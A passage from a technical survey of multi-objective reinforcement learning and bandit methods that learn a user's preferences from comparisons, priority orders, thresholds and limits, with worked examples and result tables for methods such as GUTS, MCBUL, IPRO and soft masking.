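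The simulated users also made mistakes, because the simulation added a random error to each utility before every comparison. The utilities ranged from about 1 for the worst arm to 5 for the best. GUTS did about equally well with errors of 0.1 and 0.5. With errors of 1, a user gets the order wrong about 24% of the time when two arms differ by 1. In three of the 20 runs in the 2018 paper, a series of wrong answers made GUTS switch to a worse arm. It recovered in two of them before the run ended, because it had become less certain and so asked more questions. The 2018 paper concluded that GUTS is robust to different levels of noise, but the 2021 paper, where such switches happened in many of the runs, calls it unstable when the noise is too large.

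### What theory can guarantee

Only experiments support GUTS, because Gaussian processes make it hard to prove bounds on regret. Such proofs do exist for weighted sums. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization*, by Cao, Shi and Shroff, shows that the agent has to learn about its user: if at least two arms are on the Pareto front, the regret of any algorithm that ignores preferences grows linearly for some users. The paper also gives an algorithm with near-optimal regret when both the rewards and the weights are unknown.

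This algorithm needs numerical scores, such as hotel guests' ratings of the price, the location and their stay overall. The user's weights may vary randomly from one rating to the next. This variation has a larger effect on the overall rating when the rewards are large, so good arms can be a poor source of information about the user. In an example with true average weights of (0.5, 0.5), 80 ratings of an arm with average rewards of (0.2, 0.2) gave an estimated weight vector of (0.44, 0.57), while 80 ratings of an arm with average rewards of (0.8, 0.8) gave (0.23, 0.77).

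The agent faces a conflict between pulling the arms the user likes and pulling those that reveal what the user likes. To address this, Cao and colleagues give ratings of large rewards less influence on the estimate of the weights. They also add a bonus to an arm's estimated value if the agent is unsure about the arm's rewards or could learn about the user by pulling it.

A later paper, *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026), combines the ratings with priorities that users volunteer, such as "cheap and clean hotel". This lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of √log T, which is about 2.7 when T is 1,500 rounds. Both algorithms assume that the user's preferences can be written as weights on the objectives, so neither could handle the user in the five-option example.

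### When to ask

If a user will answer only a few questions, the agent has to choose when to ask them. Early questions may be about outcomes that no arm can produce. If the agent waits until the end to ask, it will already have wasted pulls on arms whose outcomes this user would never want.

A common compromise is to question the user on a fixed schedule. *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) considers a cancer patient using a slow computer simulation to find the best treatment. In the paper's experiments, a simulated decision-maker compares two randomly chosen earlier results before each new run, and always answers correctly. The program then looks for treatments that would be good under a range of likely utility functions, because a treatment chosen for the single most likely function could be poor if that guess is wrong.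 At the end, the patient chooses from a menu of treatments.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024), in *Interactively Learning the User's Utility*, let the agent schedule its own pulls and questions, with a separate budget for each. The agent only has to recommend the best arm at the end, so poor pulls along the way do no harm beyond using up the budget. This suits an engineer testing designs in a simulator, but not the ambulance service.

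They first tested fixed schedules on 10,000 random bandits with two objectives and simulated users who had weights for those objectives. One agent pulled every arm equally often. The others used top-two Thompson sampling, which concentrates on telling the best arm from the runner-up. Half the time, such an agent pulls the arm with the highest sampled value. Otherwise, it resamples until a different arm has the highest value, then pulls that arm.

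| When the agent asks | How often it finds the best arm |
|---|---|
| At the end, after pulling every arm equally often | 66.96% |
| At the end | 67.80% |
| At the start | 72.70% |
| At regular intervals | 75.07% |
| Never, because it knows u | 83.29% |

Waiting until the end to ask the user questions was hardly better than pulling every arm equally often, because without any information about the user the agent has to study every arm on the Pareto front. Asking at the start worked better, even though the questions were unrealistic, because the answers ruled out many weights. Asking at regular intervals gave the best result of the three schedules on 86% of the bandits.

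Reymond and colleagues' own algorithm, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), treats a question as one more action that competes with the pulls. It represents its beliefs about the user by 100 possible sets of weights, and after each answer it gives more probability to those that agree. Before every action, it plans ahead:

1. It draws an imaginary bandit and an imaginary user from its current beliefs.
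2. It plays out a sequence of pulls and questions with them until both budgets run out. It tends to begin with actions that did well in earlier simulations, and finishes with top-two Thompson sampling.
3. It scores the outcome.
4. After many such simulations, it takes the action with the best average score in the real problem, updates its beliefs and starts planning again.

The researchers tried two scores. The first is 1 if the agent would recommend the imaginary bandit's best arm, and 0 otherwise. The second measures the agent's confidence. The agent draws 1,000 times from its beliefs at the end of the simulation and calculates the share of draws won by the most successful arm. If the agent's model is right, the two scores should have similar averages, but the confidence score is less noisy in each simulation.

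In a test on 30 bandits, with 1,000 runs on each, MCBUL with the confidence score found the best arm 78.38% of the time, compared with 74.48% for asking at regular intervals and 85.26% for an agent given u. Better timing therefore closed about 36% of the gap between asking at regular intervals and having u, and MCBUL beat regular intervals on all 30 bandits. With the yes-or-no score, MCBUL needed about ten times as many simulations for similar results, and even with a million simulations it beat regular intervals on only 73% of the bandits.

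This is good evidence that timing matters, but only for users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives. MCBUL as tested would never select (0.4, 0.4) in the five-option example, and its confidence score would measure confidence in the wrong arm. Reymond and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with a Gaussian process, as in GUTS, but this would add to an already heavy computation. The 78.38% result required 100,000 simulations before each action and 1,000 draws to score each simulation, and the search becomes much harder with more arms or objectives.

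MCBUL also assumes that the user will answer whenever the agent asks. Lin and colleagues designed their method for experiments that run in slow batches, such as tests of different versions of a website, where a data scientist might answer several questions in one sitting between batches. Their agent can ask about outcomes it predicts from earlier experiments, so the data scientist doesn't have to wait for new results before answering the next question.

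## How can the estimate be used in problems with many steps?

In a task with many steps, the agent chooses between policies instead of arms, and it has to train a policy before it can show the user what that policy achieves. The agent can learn a large set of policies and question the user afterwards, question the user during training, or train a single policy that takes the scalarisation function as an input. All three approaches have worked in simulations, but none of the experiments below combines a task with many steps and a non-linear function learned from a user's answers.

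The number of policies is the main obstacle. Even Deep Sea Treasure, with 60 cells and four moves, has 4⁶⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁶. Policies that also depend on the reward earned so far are even more numerous. A bandit algorithm such as GUTS can pull each of its 20 arms many times, whereas training one policy can take millions of steps. Planning ahead as MCBUL does would require simulating thousands of training runs before each question.

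### Learning the set first

An agent that already has a coverage set can find the user's favourite through comparisons, as the Amsterdam experts did with their 75 traffic settings. The hard part is learning the set. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, propose a method called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which repeatedly rules out regions where no undiscovered policy can be:

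1. The agent trains one policy per objective to maximise that objective alone, and another to minimise it. The results define a box that contains the whole Pareto front.
2. It picks a lower corner of the unexplored region, called the referent, and tries to train a policy that beats the referent in every objective.
3. If it succeeds, it adds the policy to its set. It rules out everything the new policy dominates. It also rules out everything better than the new policy in all objectives, because the training method is supposed to return only policies that nothing beats in this way.
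4. If it fails, it rules out everything that beats the referent in all objectives.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no undiscovered point on the front can be further than a chosen tolerance τ from a policy in the set.

Suppose a task has five deterministic policies with the same averages as the five-option example. In step 1, the agent finds the extremes, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), which leaves a square between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). With (0.1, 0.1) as the referent, it then finds (0.4, 0.4), the policy that no weights can pick out. Two rectangles remain, with lower corners at (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1). No policy beats either corner in both objectives, so the agent stops after two more attempts. Before the agent finds (0.4, 0.4), an undiscovered policy could differ from the nearest known one by up to 0.8 in some objective. Afterwards, the limit is 0.3.

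For step 2, the agent maximises

s(v) = minⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ)

where r is the referent, λⱼ adjusts for the range of objective j, and ρ is a small number. This is a Chebyshev function, which IPRO uses only to search the front. Shah and Jeewa varied the weights in their experiments, whereas IPRO moves the reference point.

If step 2 always gives the right answer, IPRO is guaranteed to find a set within τ of the whole front. The number of attempts is at most

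N₁N₂…N_d − (N₁ − 1)(N₂ − 1)…(N_d − 1)

where Nⱼ is the range of objective j divided by τ, rounded up. With a range of 1 and τ = 0.1, this is 19 attempts for two objectives and 468,559 for six. Each attempt may be a full training run, although in practice the agent saves effort by using one network that takes the referent as an input.

The condition on step 2 is hard to meet. For deterministic policies with memory, finding a policy that beats a given referent is NP-hard, so the experiments use ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which can fail even when a suitable policy exists. The agent would then wrongly rule out a region, and it can correct the mistake only if a later policy lies there. Training methods with stronger guarantees exist for stochastic policies, but *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) lists testing them within IPRO as future work.

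The tolerance also applies to outcomes, and a small difference in outcomes can matter a lot to a user. If the set contains (0.35, 0.35) instead of (0.4, 0.4), the user with u = 6.25xy loses 0.23 of a possible utility of 1, and a user who needs at least 0.4 in both objectives loses all of it.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart (a mining task with three objectives) and MO-Reacher (a robot arm task with four). For each method, the table shows the largest gap between a point on the best known front and the nearest policy the method found, so lower is better. A2C adjusts the whole policy using policy gradients, and DQN is a form of Q-learning.

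| | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weights) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weights) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The weight-based methods did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, where part of the front is concave, and best on Minecart, whose designers intended a convex front. But even on Minecart, IPRO with policy gradients did better when the researchers simulated users with random non-linear utility functions and measured the most utility any of them would lose. This test is more relevant for an agent that doesn't know u. IPRO tended to need more experience than its competitors because it learns one policy at a time, while they learn many together.

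### When single episodes count

IPRO compares average returns, so its set is designed for SER. Under ESR, the agent has to compare whole distributions of return vectors instead.

Hayes and colleagues define a test for this called ESR dominance. Let F_X(v) be the probability that policy X returns at most v₁ in the first objective, at most v₂ in the second, and so on. Low values are good, because they mean that poor results are rare. X dominates Y if

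F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v

The policies that no other policy dominates form the ESR set. The paper's example is a bandit with five arms, two of which matter here:

- Arm 1 yields (0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (5, 4) with probability 0.6, for an average of (3, 2.8).
- Arm 5 yields (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) with probability 0.3, for an average of (2.6, 1.5).

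Arm 1 has the better average in both objectives and is the only arm on the Pareto front. But a user who needs at least 2 in the first objective every time should choose arm 5 over arm 1, because arm 1 falls below 2 40% of the time and arm 5 never does. The ESR set contains both arms.

To learn such a set, the agent must estimate how often each return vector occurs. Hayes and colleagues count the vectors in a table, and their agent needed about 100,000 pulls to identify the ESR set of this small bandit. It needed about 120,000 in a second test, where the arms were five vaccines that differed in safety and effectiveness.

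The test can also discard a policy that some users would prefer. The proof that it is safe covers two objectives and assumes that having more of one never makes a gain in the other more valuable. The product xy violates this assumption, because an extra unit of x is worth more when y is high. Röpke gives a pair of distributions that shows the problem:

- X yields (2, 4) with probability ⅔ and (4, 2) with probability ⅓.
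- Y yields (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability ⅓.

X passes the test against Y, so Y is not in the ESR set. But a user with u = xy gets a utility of 8 from X every time and 9.33 on average from Y.

Röpke's stricter rule also requires X to have a strictly better distribution in at least one objective taken alone. In this example, each objective has the same distribution under X and Y, so the agent keeps both. The resulting set contains the whole Pareto front and the favourites of all users who satisfy the assumption above, but it can still miss the favourites of other users. A stronger test, which compares the probabilities of every "upper set" of outcomes, is safe for any monotone u, but it takes much more computation and leaves more policies to choose from.

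Röpke's advice is to "learn large, prune later". The agent learns a set broad enough for both criteria, then reduces it once it has more information about the user. If the user cares about averages, for example, it can keep only the Pareto front. This avoids retraining, but the first set can be very large.

### Asking during training

Any one user has no use for much of a coverage set. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) uses the user's choices to narrow the search during training. The algorithm combines two earlier methods. The first, prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning (PGMORL), trains a group of policies with different weights. It predicts which combinations of policy and weights would improve the front most, and trains those next. The second, E-NAUTILUS, starts from a finished front. It shows the user a few points chosen to be worse than the front,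 lets them pick one, and then shows only points that improve on their choice in every objective.

Zeng's algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains the first policies without asking anything, because their behaviour is too erratic for a choice between them to mean much.
2. It shows the user the current front, and the user picks a favourite.
3. It sets a limit slightly below the favourite's score z in each objective, at z − δ√|z|.
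4. It continues training only policies that meet every limit, and then returns to step 2.

If δ is 0.1 and the favourite scores (−4, −1), the limits are −4.2 and −1.1. The small margin leaves some room for exploration. As the user picks better policies, the limits rise and the search narrows to one part of the front.

The algorithm never estimates u. It only learns which policy is the user's current favourite, so it can't predict what they would think of a policy they haven't seen. It also trains every policy on a weighted sum, so nothing directs it towards policies in concave parts of the Pareto front, even if the user would prefer them. Zeng tested the algorithm only with simulated users and left non-linear preferences to future work.

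The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to climb out of a valley quickly while using little fuel. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run fast with little effort. The simulated user had a target score and always picked the policy closest to it. The table shows the average number of training steps, in millions, before a policy reached the target. Each figure is based on five runs, which stopped after 5 million steps in Mountain Car and 7.5 million in HalfCheetah.

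| Task and target | With user's picks | PGMORL alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, balanced | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Mountain Car, mostly time | 2.93 | all 5 runs failed |
| Mountain Car, mostly fuel | 1.58 | 3.10 (2 failed) |
| HalfCheetah, balanced | 3.85 (2 failed) | 1.69 |
| HalfCheetah, mostly speed | 6.23 (4 failed) | 2.65 (1 failed) |
| HalfCheetah, mostly low effort | 3.07 | 6.54 (4 failed) |

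The averages seem to include failed runs, so the number of failures is the safer comparison. Zeng concludes that the user's picks speed up learning when preferences are lopsided. That was true for three of the four lopsided targets, but when the target favoured speed in HalfCheetah, the picks made the results much worse. For both balanced targets, PGMORL was faster without the picks.

Zeng's explanation is that an agent can reach a balanced policy by several routes, for example by training a fast policy to use less fuel or an economical one to go faster. The limits block these routes. For a lopsided target, they mostly save the agent from training policies the user doesn't want.

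The limits also make the agent more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to a policy don't improve it but a very different policy would be better. In HalfCheetah, the simulated user often picked the same policy for several rounds without any improvement. In one run, no policy met the limits, so the agent had none left to train. A real user might notice the lack of progress and pick a different policy, and Zeng suggests relaxing the limits automatically when the agent gets stuck.

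Zeng also compared asking the user during training with asking afterwards. To ask afterwards, Zeng ran E-NAUTILUS on the front that PGMORL had found. Neither approach was consistently better. In Mountain Car, no final policy from one approach dominated any from the other. In HalfCheetah, asking afterwards generally gave better policies for a user with equal weights, while asking during training found better policies for low effort. These results come from only three runs per setting.

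The agent also has few kinds of behaviour to show in its early questions. In *LEMUR*, the agent begins by ignoring rewards and trying to visit as many different states as possible. This gives the teachers more varied behaviour to compare than if the agent had practised only one way of doing the task.

### One policy for many functions

The agent can also train a single policy that changes its behaviour according to u. If u is a weighted sum, the policy only needs the weights as an extra input, as in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. This is harder if u is an arbitrary non-linear function, because a short list of weights can't describe it.

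Deschamps and colleagues' method, utility-based soft masking, approximates the function with a grid. It rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into r intervals, and averages u over each of the resulting rᵈ cells. With two objectives and r = 2, for example, u = xy becomes the four numbers 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.5625.

These numbers form a mask M for the policy network. In each hidden layer, the agent multiplies every connection weight in W by the corresponding number in M:

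output = σ((M ⊙ W) × input + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, b is the layer's constant term and σ is its non-linear function. Connections beyond the end of the mask keep their full strength for every user. Similar scalarisation functions produce similar masks, so the network can reuse what it learned for one user for others with similar preferences.

The grid becomes coarser as the number of objectives grows. A layer with 64 × 64 connections has room for 4,096 numbers, which allows 64 intervals per objective with two objectives, 16 with three and four with six. Coarse cells also hide thresholds. With r = 2, a user who needs at least 0.4 in the second objective has a value of 0.2 in both lower cells, and so does a user who values every outcome there at 0.2, so the policy can't use the mask to distinguish them.

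The researchers added the mask to EUPG, the policy gradient method for ESR, and trained the agent on a sequence of random non-linear functions. The agent had no advance information about which function would come next and couldn't store a separate policy for each. They compared EUPG with the mask to EUPG alone and to two standard ways to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to important connections, and context-dependent gating switches off a different fixed set of units for each task. The table shows the average utility on a separate set of random functions at the end of training, where 1 is the maximum.

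| | Deep Sea Treasure | Four-Room | Minecart | Fruit Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUPG alone | 0.420 | 0.514 | 0.832 | 0.269 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | not reported | 0.584 | 0.781 | 0.380 |
| With context-dependent gating | not reported | 0.638 | 0.839 | 0.265 |
| With utility-based soft masking | 0.460 | 0.768 | 0.871 | 0.270 |

Soft masking did best on three of the four tasks, and its gain was by far the largest in Four-Room. In Fruit Tree, which has six objectives, every method settled early on one poor option and stayed there. Elastic weight consolidation happened to settle on a better one, and simply encouraging more exploration produced similar gains.

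The test suits the method, because the researchers also generated the random functions on a grid. More importantly, Deschamps and colleagues give the agent the exact function each time, so it never has to infer u from a user's answers. In principle, an agent could average a Gaussian process's estimate over the same cells and update the mask after each answer. But the estimate might be wrong or not monotone, and these experiments don't show how such errors would affect the policy.

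### When the estimate or the preference changes

The three designs differ most in what they cost and in how they cope with change:

| | Learn a set, then ask | Ask during training | One policy with u as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Covers the whole front | Concentrates on one part of the front | Covers many functions with one network |
| Questions | Only after training; at most 22 per query type in Amsterdam | One choice per round of training | None, but something else has to supply u |
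| If u or its estimate changes | Switch to another policy | Pick an older policy or train again | Recalculate the mask |

An agent with a complete set can switch policies immediately. Zeng's agent can return to an older policy outside the current limits, but it may have stopped improving that part of the front long ago. A masked policy can also respond immediately, but its performance depends on how similar the new function is to those it trained on.

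A complete set is therefore the safest choice for a passenger who suddenly has an emergency, if the car had time to learn one before the first trip. Deschamps and colleagues designed their method for agents that start work without this learning phase. They also note that the full set for non-linear users may be infinite, while a single network has a fixed size. They use ESR because averaging over episodes makes little sense when the user wanted different things in different episodes.

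An agent that learns u from answers also has to notice when the user's preference changes. The Gaussian process model assumes that every answer comes from the same function, so it initially treats a change of mind as a series of mistakes. In the earlier example with two candidate functions, suppose the user has given ten answers that favour 6.25xy and then begins to prefer (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4). With σ = 0.2, the agent needs five of the new answers before it considers (x + y)/2 more likely. A passenger in a hurry would do better to tell the car that their preference has changed, so it can give the old answers less weight or ignore them for the day.

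## Can a priority order, limits or examples replace comparisons?

Instead of comparing outcomes, a user can rank the objectives, set limits on them or show the agent what to do. A ranking is the easiest of these to give, but it usually doesn't specify how much of one objective the user would give up for another. With limits, a user who knows the right numbers can pick out any point on the Pareto front. A demonstration can provide as much information as many comparisons, but an agent that turns it into weights loses much of that information.

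### Conciliator steering

A priority order ranks the objectives by importance, with no numbers attached. In *Conciliator Steering*, Pyykölä, Bochenina and Ruotsalainen (2024) combine such an order with a technique called reward transfer to look for the policy a user prefers under ESR. They note that an agent can approximate the scalarisation function by fitting a model to its interactions with the user, but that this requires feedback that is both exact and easy to give. An order is easy to give, since a passenger who can't say how many minutes a smooth ride is worth may still know that comfort matters more than speed.

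The researchers tested their algorithm on Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine task. They report that it found the policies users preferred, with simple interaction and negligible bias, and that no earlier method could do this. Comparisons were already simple enough for the traffic experts in Amsterdam, so their claim of novelty is most plausible for ESR, which the Amsterdam method did not address.

But Deep Sea Treasure is a poor test of ESR, because ESR and SER can disagree there only if the agent randomises. On the original map, the ten treasures and the shortest routes to them are as follows:

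| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

Suppose a user values the treasure in full if it arrives within 14 steps and not at all if it arrives later. The best fixed route brings back a treasure worth 50. An agent that tosses a coin between the treasures worth 16 and 124 brings back 70 on average and takes 14 steps on average. Under SER this is worth 70, but under ESR it is worth only 8, because half the trips are late. An experiment on this map could therefore expose only one mistake about ESR, which is randomising to get a better average.

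A task with random rewards, such as the one in which a cook gathers fish and wood, would be a better test. Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem would be even harder for an agent that relies on a priority order. With u = xy, the agent should prioritise whichever objective is still at zero after the random first reward, so an agent that always puts the same objective first scores 8 under ESR instead of 16.

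Pyykölä and colleagues also compared their algorithm's energy use with that of training a fully connected neural network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Both ran on a personal laptop, and on average the algorithm used a fraction of the energy and caused a fraction of the carbon dioxide emissions. This is good evidence that the algorithm uses little energy on a task of this size, but it is not evidence that a priority order saves energy, because the image classifier solves a different problem. A comparison with another multi-objective algorithm on the same map would be more informative.

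### How much an order can tell the agent

There are d! ways to rank d objectives without ties:

| Objectives | Orders without ties | Orders with ties allowed | Yes-or-no answers needed to convey an order without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | at least 7 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | at least 10 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 1,622,632,573 | at least 26 |

Deep Sea Treasure has two objectives and ten routes on its front. If ten users each have a different favourite route, they can still give only two different priority orders. Any algorithm that learns nothing else about them can therefore choose at most two different routes, so at least eight users will not get their favourite. If users can also call the objectives equally important, at least seven will not.

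Something else must therefore supply the rest of the preference. In Conciliator steering, the obvious candidate is reward transfer. If reward transfer uses more information from the user, the user is giving more than a priority order, and the extra effort should count as part of the interaction. If it follows a fixed rule, the rule's designer has decided for the user how much treasure a step is worth.

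The counting argument also affects how much weight to give a finding of negligible bias. Suppose researchers test an algorithm on one user who wants the most treasure and one who wants the shortest trip. An algorithm that can find only those two routes would show no bias in this test. A convincing test would need to include a user for each of the ten routes and show how the algorithm distinguishes users who give the same priority order.

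One fixed rule, familiar in decision analysis, is to average all the weights that fit the order. With two objectives, the more important one has a weight between 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.75. In general, the objective in position k gets

w_k = (1/d) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/d)

With three objectives, this gives weights of about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The result is still a weighted sum, so it can't find an option in a dent in the front, such as (0.4, 0.4) in the five-option example.

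The rule also depends on the units. Suppose a submarine's user says that time matters more than treasure, and the designer applies weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to the raw scores. The nearest treasure scores −0.5 and the furthest scores 16.75, so the agent takes the longest route even though the user put time first. Rescaling both objectives to run from 0 to 1 fixes this example. But "comfort matters more than speed" still doesn't settle whether to accept one jolt to save half an hour. A passenger might rank comfort first in general and gladly accept that jolt.

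An order is more useful when there are many objectives and the user's preferences are close to a weighted sum on a common scale. An order of six objectives rules out all but 1/720 of the possible weight vectors, as much as nine or ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could. Participants in the donor heart study, which had six objectives, answered about 40 questions each. Asking for an order first might have reduced that number. Comparisons would still be necessary, because even with the order known, the largest of the six weights can be anything from just over ⅙ to nearly 1.

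The user with u = 6.25xy can't give a priority order, because they treat both objectives alike. They could truthfully say the objectives are equally important, but so could a user with equal weights, who prefers either of the better extremes to (0.4, 0.4). The agent would need at least one comparison to tell these two users apart.

### Strict priorities

The simplest way to act on a priority order is to compare outcomes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The agent looks at the most important objective first and considers the next one only to break a tie. *CONCUR* (2026) describes lexicographic reinforcement learning as maximising rewards in a fixed order of priority. *CONCUR* itself applies a priority directly to the scores of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

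In Deep Sea Treasure, a strict priority order sends the submarine to the treasure worth 124 if treasure comes first and to the one worth 1 if time does. On the original map, these are also the only two routes that any choice of weights can produce. A user who would be happiest with a treasure worth 50 after 14 steps gets nothing close to it.

Adding objectives does little to increase the number of policies a priority order can select. If exact ties are rare, the top objective almost always determines the agent's choice, so the 120 possible orders of five objectives lead to only about five different policies. The Amsterdam traffic problem had 11 objectives and 75 undominated settings. The experts could have ranked the objectives in almost 40 million ways, but without ties a strict order could have selected at most 11 of the settings, one for each possible top objective.

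A strict priority order also conflicts with the idea of a scalarisation function. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) cites it as a preference that no utility function can represent, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved. To see why, suppose that two objectives can take any value between 0 and 1, that the first has priority, and that some function u gives higher numbers to better outcomes.

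1. For every value x of the first objective, (x, 1) is better than (x, 0). There must be a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
2. If x′ is larger than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1). The gap for x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and each gap needs a different one.
4. There are more values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to go round.

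An agent that learns u from comparisons can therefore never represent such a user exactly, however many answers it gets. The practical harm is smaller than this suggests, because the proof needs infinitely many outcomes. In Deep Sea Treasure, where treasures on the original map have whole-number values and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the function

u = 1,000 × treasure + time reward

ranks every outcome exactly as a strict order with treasure first would. This is a weighted sum, which explains why strict priorities reach no further into the dents of the front than weights do.

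Even with infinitely many outcomes, the agent may not need a function that ranks all of them correctly. Rodriguez-Soto studies when a preference has a "quasi-representative" utility function, which gives the same best policies as the preference but may rank other policies differently. An agent that only has to act well could use such a function where one exists.

### Nearly equal outcomes

Few people mean a priority so strictly that they would give up any amount of speed for the tiniest gain in comfort. A designer could let the agent treat small differences as ties, but this can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose comfort comes first, differences of up to 0.5 count as ties, and there are three trips:

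| | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 6.0 | 3 |
| Trip B | 5.6 | 5 |
| Trip C | 5.2 | 7 |

B beats A, because their comfort is nearly the same and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their comfort differs by 0.8. No scalarisation function can express these preferences, since u would have to rise from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

The agent can avoid the circle by measuring from the best value available. It finds the most comfortable trip, keeps every trip within 0.5 of it and chooses the fastest of those, which is B. But if a road closure removes trip A, which the agent would not have chosen anyway, B becomes the most comfortable trip left. C is then within the tolerance, so the passenger would see the car switch from B to C.

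Robots need a way to apply priorities while they adjust their movements. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) ranks several costs and improves the lowest-priority one as far as the others allow. The method starts from ∇f, the gradient of the cost f that expresses the preference, and looks for the nearest direction d that satisfies

⟨∇g, d⟩ ≥ φ

where g is a cost with higher priority. The robot moves against d, so the condition ensures that each small step reduces g at least at the rate φ. If following the preference already does this, the method changes nothing.

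Suppose ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 1. Following the preference alone would increase g, because ⟨∇g, ∇f⟩ = −1. The nearest direction that meets the condition is (0, 1). If there are several higher-priority costs and the robot can't meet all their conditions, it takes the conditions in order of priority and satisfies each as well as it can without compromising those above it.

The order settles what the robot gives up first, but not how quickly it must reduce each cost. That depends on

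φ = min(αg, β‖∇g‖²)

with separate values of α and β for each higher-priority cost. A hierarchy of four costs, three of them above the one the robot is optimising, needs six such numbers as well as the order.

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) provides experimental evidence that these numbers matter. Its agents navigate houses while pursuing several objectives, including safety, exploration and short paths. One method it tested gives extra emphasis to the objective that has priority, and the number ν controls how much. This method failed to make paths more efficient when efficiency had priority. The researchers suspect they chose the wrong ν, but they would have had to retrain the policy for each new value they tried.

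Their own policy is trained on random weights, and its behaviour can be changed afterwards. Raising the safety weight from 0.2 to 0.9 made the agent safer, but it also explored less of the house. A user who says only "safety first" could want almost any weight in that range.

### Thresholds

Thresholded lexicographic ordering adds a target for every objective except the last. The agent ignores any improvement beyond a target, so once it meets the target for the most important objective, it turns to the next. With two objectives and a target t for the first, it compares min(v₁, t) and uses v₂ to break ties.

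In Deep Sea Treasure, a user who needs at least 50 in treasure and then wants the quickest trip gets the 14-step route. A user who needs at least 16 gets the nine-step route. Changing this threshold lets the agent reach all ten routes, including the eight that weights and strict priorities miss. In the five-option example, a threshold of 0.4 on the first objective selects (0.4, 0.4).

This works for any point on the Pareto front. Let v* be the outcome the user wants, and set the thresholds at its scores in every objective except the last. v* meets all of them. If another outcome also met them and did better in the last objective, it would dominate v*, which is impossible for a point on the front. So d − 1 thresholds can describe any favourite. A weighted sum can also be described by d − 1 weights, but it can't select an outcome in a dent in the front.

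The order of the objectives matters mainly when the agent can't meet every target at once, because it then determines which target the agent misses. Suppose a passenger wants at least 6 for both speed and comfort, but the only good trips score 8 for speed and 3 for comfort, or 5 for speed and 6 for comfort. If speed comes first, the agent chooses the first trip. If comfort comes first, it chooses the second.

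The user has to know the targets in advance, and gTLO, which applies thresholded ordering with deep reinforcement learning, also needs them in advance. Users sometimes do know them. For example, a flight leaves at a fixed time, and the user in the Space Traders task of Ding and colleagues requires 88% of ships to arrive safely. Otherwise, the agent has to ask. It could find the right one of ten treasure thresholds with at most four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether a treasure of 8 would be enough and halving the list each time. These questions are easy to answer, but they are no longer a priority order, and more objectives require more thresholds.

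A threshold can also be too rigid. The first objective has absolute priority until it reaches its threshold, so an agent with a comfort target of 4 would accept any loss of speed to raise comfort from 3.8 to 3.9. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay on AI safety, compares a system that secures a set amount of alignment before it maximises performance with one that trades the two off more flexibly. The flexible system solved a toy problem faster, but one toy problem is little evidence about which is better in general.

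### Soft and hard limits

Users may find it more natural to set limits than to compare options. A hard limit is the worst score they would accept, and a soft limit is the score they would like to reach. *Active-MoSH* (2025) lets users set both, and includes a study of how people used it to choose images. Choosing an image is a one-off decision, and no policy has to be trained before the user can see an option.

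The two limits divide each objective into three ranges: unacceptable, acceptable and good. One simple way to turn them into a score is

s(v) = (v − h) / (g − h)

where h is the hard limit and g the soft one. The score is 0 at the hard limit and 1 at the soft limit, and the agent can cap it at 1. Suppose a passenger sets a hard limit of 2 and a soft limit of 6 for speed, and limits of 4 and 7 for comfort.

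| Trip | Speed | Comfort | Speed score | Comfort score | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1 | unacceptable | – | – |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

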